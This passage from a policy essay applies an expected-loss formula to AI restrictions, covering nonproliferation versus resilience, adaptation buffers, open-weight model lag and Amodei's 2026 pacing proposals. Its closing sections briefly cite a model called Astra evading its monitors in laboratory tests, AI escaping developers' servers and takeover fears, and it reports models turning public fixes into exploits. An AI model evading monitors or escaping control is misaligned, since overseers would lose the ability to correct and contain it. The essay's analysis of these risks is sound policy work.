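Another reply is that a restriction might prevent a catastrophe but might also make one more likely by driving development to less careful companies. With L at 5 million and p at 4%, the expected loss is 200,000 units, so a restriction that changes it by 1% in either direction changes it by 2,000 units. The direct cost of 20 units is small by comparison. A huge L therefore makes it much more important to know whether the restriction helps at all, which is often the least certain part.

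Delay may also do more harm than it seems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right about the cures, a long enough delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

These replies only discredit tiny probabilities someone invented to go with a frightening story. They don't apply to a 5% chance of disaster, which is the sort of risk people routinely insure against.

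### Resilience or nonproliferation

Most of the public argument about catastrophic misuse is about e and C. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that nonproliferation will prevent less and cost more as AI spreads. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no similar bottleneck, so to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, a government would eventually have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to models on developers' own servers. Even then, a single advance that made training cheaper could defeat the effort.

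Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these marks it has, the stronger its justification should be. Some of the rules discussed earlier would score as follows:

| Rule | Acts on anticipated harm | Burdens people who didn't cause it | Bypasses normal process |
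|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order against Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a private letter |
| Export controls on chips | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the agency issued public rules but introduced some of them quickly |
| Mandatory DNA screening, as proposed in Congress | Mostly | Yes, though lightly | No |

The marks are a useful warning about the abuse of power, but they don't measure a policy's cost. Mandatory screening has two of them, and Kapoor and Narayanan rightly support better screening anyway because it is cheap. The Anthropic order has all three, yet it would have been justified if the bypass had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do. The third mark matters most when outsiders cannot check the evidence, as with the Anthropic order.

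Their alternative is resilience. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies, rewards for people who report flaws in a wider range of products, and better early-warning systems. In the formula, resilience has the great advantage of being worthwhile under either framing. Suppose a programme costs 15 units and cuts L by 30%. If p is 10%, it prevents an expected loss of 15 from new dangers, which covers its cost, and any protection against ordinary hackers is an added benefit. It also weakens the case for containment, because reducing L from 500 to 350 raises the break-even probability for the leaky restriction from 40% to 57%.

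Governments have sometimes moved from containment towards ordinary law. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have at times taken on new powers, for example when terrorists began using dynamite and the FBI expanded its surveillance.

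The weak point in Kapoor and Narayanan's case is that taxpayers, hospitals and small businesses have to pay for resilience, even if it imposes no costs on AI companies, as they say. Many of those hospitals and businesses have neglected security for years. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the coordination this needs. They predict that policymakers who don't invest in resilience may end up taking extraordinary measures that are "more onerous and less effective". A programme that Congress never funds does not reduce L at all, so officials might reasonably choose an imperfect restriction over an excellent but unfunded plan.

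They also draw heavily on cybersecurity, where society has had many chances to learn. Teenagers brought down leading shopping sites in the early years of the web, and the sites recovered. An engineered pandemic might not allow such learning, because the first failure could kill millions. Screening and stockpiles would still help, but the argument that defenders eventually catch up is less comforting in that case.

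The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about p. By their account, he accepts that AI has so far affected jobs and growth much as a normal technology would, but he considers its risks abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. He thinks this justifies "extraordinary" regulations, including ones that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

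Mythos Preview supports Thompson's point about emergence, since Anthropic did not specifically train it to find or exploit flaws. That is a good reason to raise p and an even better reason to test every new model. But someone could accept everything Thompson says about AI and still prefer Kapoor and Narayanan's policies. If a restriction has a break-even probability of 40%, it is still not worth adopting when p rises from 10% to 30%. Kapoor and Narayanan also complain that Thompson is vague about which restrictions he wants, which matters because e and C depend on the details.

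### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes a compromise in which a temporary restriction allows time to build resilience. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts with the fact that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

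Policies that limit who can build the best models have what Toner calls a frontier target. Policies that stop terrorists from getting help with smallpox have a fixed-capability target, because the danger stays the same however far the frontier advances. Restrictions can work for a long time against a frontier target but gradually stop working against a fixed one. Toner compares the fixed case to a world in which making a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large garden, since soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

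Toner therefore treats the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the best ones as an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Governments could plan for recovery from a major attack, improve disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment and help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. They could also lengthen the buffer by forecasting a capability earlier or slightly delaying its spread.

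This is a better plan than indefinite nonproliferation, and it explains why the short hold in the first table can be worthwhile even though it stops so little. The hold itself only delays an attack. Its benefit lasts only if people use the time to make repairs, so a delay without a repair programme has an e close to zero.

Toner partly agrees with people who think defenders will always be able to beat last year's AI with this year's, but a hospital with no security staff gains nothing from a better model it never installs. She also admits that the buffer could be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once or a new technique suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking.

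### How long a head start lasts

The length of the buffer depends largely on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score on an index of general ability to the day the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. In late 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, while the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, trailed by 175.

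Other measures give broadly similar figures. Epoch AI's own index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

The estimates depend a good deal on the test, though. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, puts the widest gap at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest at 2.2 months. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It also finds a lag of about 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar tasks.

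One index even showed the gap nearly closed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 when it became available to paying users in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. None of these tests measures the ability to make a weapon, which could spread faster or more slowly than general skill.

A capability probably stays out of open-weight models for three to six months after a closed model with that capability goes on sale, and perhaps for up to ten. It may stay contained for longer if the developer first keeps the model private, since the measurements start only at public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A rule binding only American developers would not extend the delay much, because the open-weight developer closest behind the closed models is Chinese.

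These figures can replace the guess about e. Suppose defenders start work as soon as a closed model appears, repair weak points at a steady rate and finish after T months. Attackers get an equivalent open model after h months, and their attacks do damage in proportion to the weak points that remain. If everyone had got the capability at once, attackers would have had the most targets in the early months, which the head start removes. The share of the loss prevented is

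e = 1 − (1 − h/T)²

With a head start of four months, L at 500 and C at 2, the results are:

| Time defenders need to finish | e | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56% | 0.7% |
| 3 years | 21% | 1.9% |
| 10 years | 7% | 6.1% |

A short hold looks much better here than in the first table, where an e of 0.05 would mean that repairs took about 13 years. A year seems more than enough to repair browsers and phones, which update themselves, but old hospital equipment could easily need ten. The formula probably overstates the hold's benefit, because defenders rarely start on the first day and some never finish. For slow repairs, cutting the head start to two months roughly halves the benefit.

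Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3 could study Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Once a fix is public, defenders may therefore have only until the next update before an attacker can use it, no matter how long the newest closed models are held back. This is a strong reason to ship fixes faster, as CISA has told federal agencies to do, and to keep them private until they are ready to ship.

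On this evidence, holding back a dangerous capability for a few months is usually worth trying if defenders get access first and the hold has an end date. A restriction meant to last for years would need far more evidence, because its drawbacks continue after open models have caught up.

### The November 2026 pacing proposals

Amodei's newest proposals mostly concern a different target. In September, he argued that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". This resembles Toner's buffer, except that the time is mainly for the people building the models. His November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law with five elements. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

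Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the plan, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally.
- Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly better model to improve the next one.
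- They could not train or deploy models above set levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period is the most novel part. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

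Open-weight models catch up within months, but this is not a decisive objection because these are frontier targets. It matters more whether the other leading developers wait too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A voluntary delay therefore sets back the company that makes it and may not slow the field much. If a law imposed the same delay on all the leading developers, e would be higher and none would lose ground to the others.

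An American law would not apply to China. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the waiting period delayed every new generation of American models by the full 60 to 90 days and Chinese companies did not slow down, that lead would be gone after two to six generations. The actual delay should be shorter, because other work continues during the wait. But the lead may be smaller too, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best public closed models. Amodei also wants tighter export controls and coordination with China, and a long waiting period would probably need both.

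The Trump adviser David Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs but that the approach "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right that C varies by company. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and half the revenue of one earning $100 million.

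However, a law limited to the frontier would exempt most of those small models. Sacks's objection is stronger for a new company about to reach the frontier, and would be stronger still if legislators extended the rules to smaller models. They may want to, because safety advocates, according to VandeHei and Allen, also worry about smaller models that users can download and strip of their protections. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying for the evaluators itself or by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

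In September, Sacks argued that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability is a form of absorption and works well when courts can identify the harm and the company can pay for it. It works badly for the largest losses. If a company is worth 100 units and risks causing a loss of 500, its owners have no financial reason to care about the 400 it could not pay, and no lawsuit can undo the damage. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks Anthropic's plans are far too weak, agrees with him on this point (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

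Amodei also has an interest in the result. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. That is a good reason to let someone else decide how long to wait, but not to reject waiting. The companies have so far answered only to themselves. The accord they signed at the White House on September 29 is voluntary, and by early December, as VandeHei and Allen observe, Amodei's September appeal had produced no new law.

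### Inputs that nobody can measure

The historical cases are most informative about C. The cost figures for unsold chips, suspended research grants and withdrawn AI models are incomplete, but they give a sense of scale. The cases also give some idea of e, because people can count smuggled chips, broken keys and the months until a rival catches up. Prevented disasters leave no record, whether a restriction or ordinary patching prevented them, so their absence from the evidence doesn't clearly favour either policy.

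The cases are much less useful for estimating p. Officials argued over these capabilities because they already looked alarming, so the share that proved to be new is a poor guide to whether the next one will be. L is easier to estimate for cyberattacks and pandemics because the losses from NotPetya and Covid give a starting point, but a new-class framing implies that the next loss might be far larger.

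Loss of control is the hardest case because all the important inputs are missing. No society has lost control of an AI system on a large scale, so there is no baseline, and the possible losses range from an expensive cleanup to human extinction. People have long experience of adapting to criminals with better weapons, but none of living alongside machines more capable than themselves. Laboratory tests can show that a model sometimes evades its monitors when told to, as Astra did, but they can't show how likely it is to do so without being told to in a year's time. Toner says her argument does not cover loss of control.

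Toner also suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation are at least as worried about an AI takeover but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. If so, they are using an accelerant framing for a new-class fear, which leads them to defend the wrong policy. A permanent ban on dangerous knowledge would do little about a model that escapes from its developer's servers, but tighter security and a pause before the model trains its successor might do a lot. Amodei's essays are clearer because they name loss of control as a reason to slow down.

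The formula can at least show what a supporter of the waiting period has to believe. Suppose the wait does 20 units of harm and would prevent a twentieth of the loss. It is worthwhile only if p × L is more than 400. Someone who puts the loss from losing control at 500 units has to be more than 80% sure that it will otherwise happen, while someone who puts the loss at 50,000 needs a probability of more than 0.8%. People who agree about every test result could therefore still disagree about the law.

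Anthropic could provide better evidence on e by publishing what its staff and outside evaluators found during each 14-day wait and what they changed as a result. Outsiders could then begin to judge whether waiting 60 or 90 days would prevent anything more.
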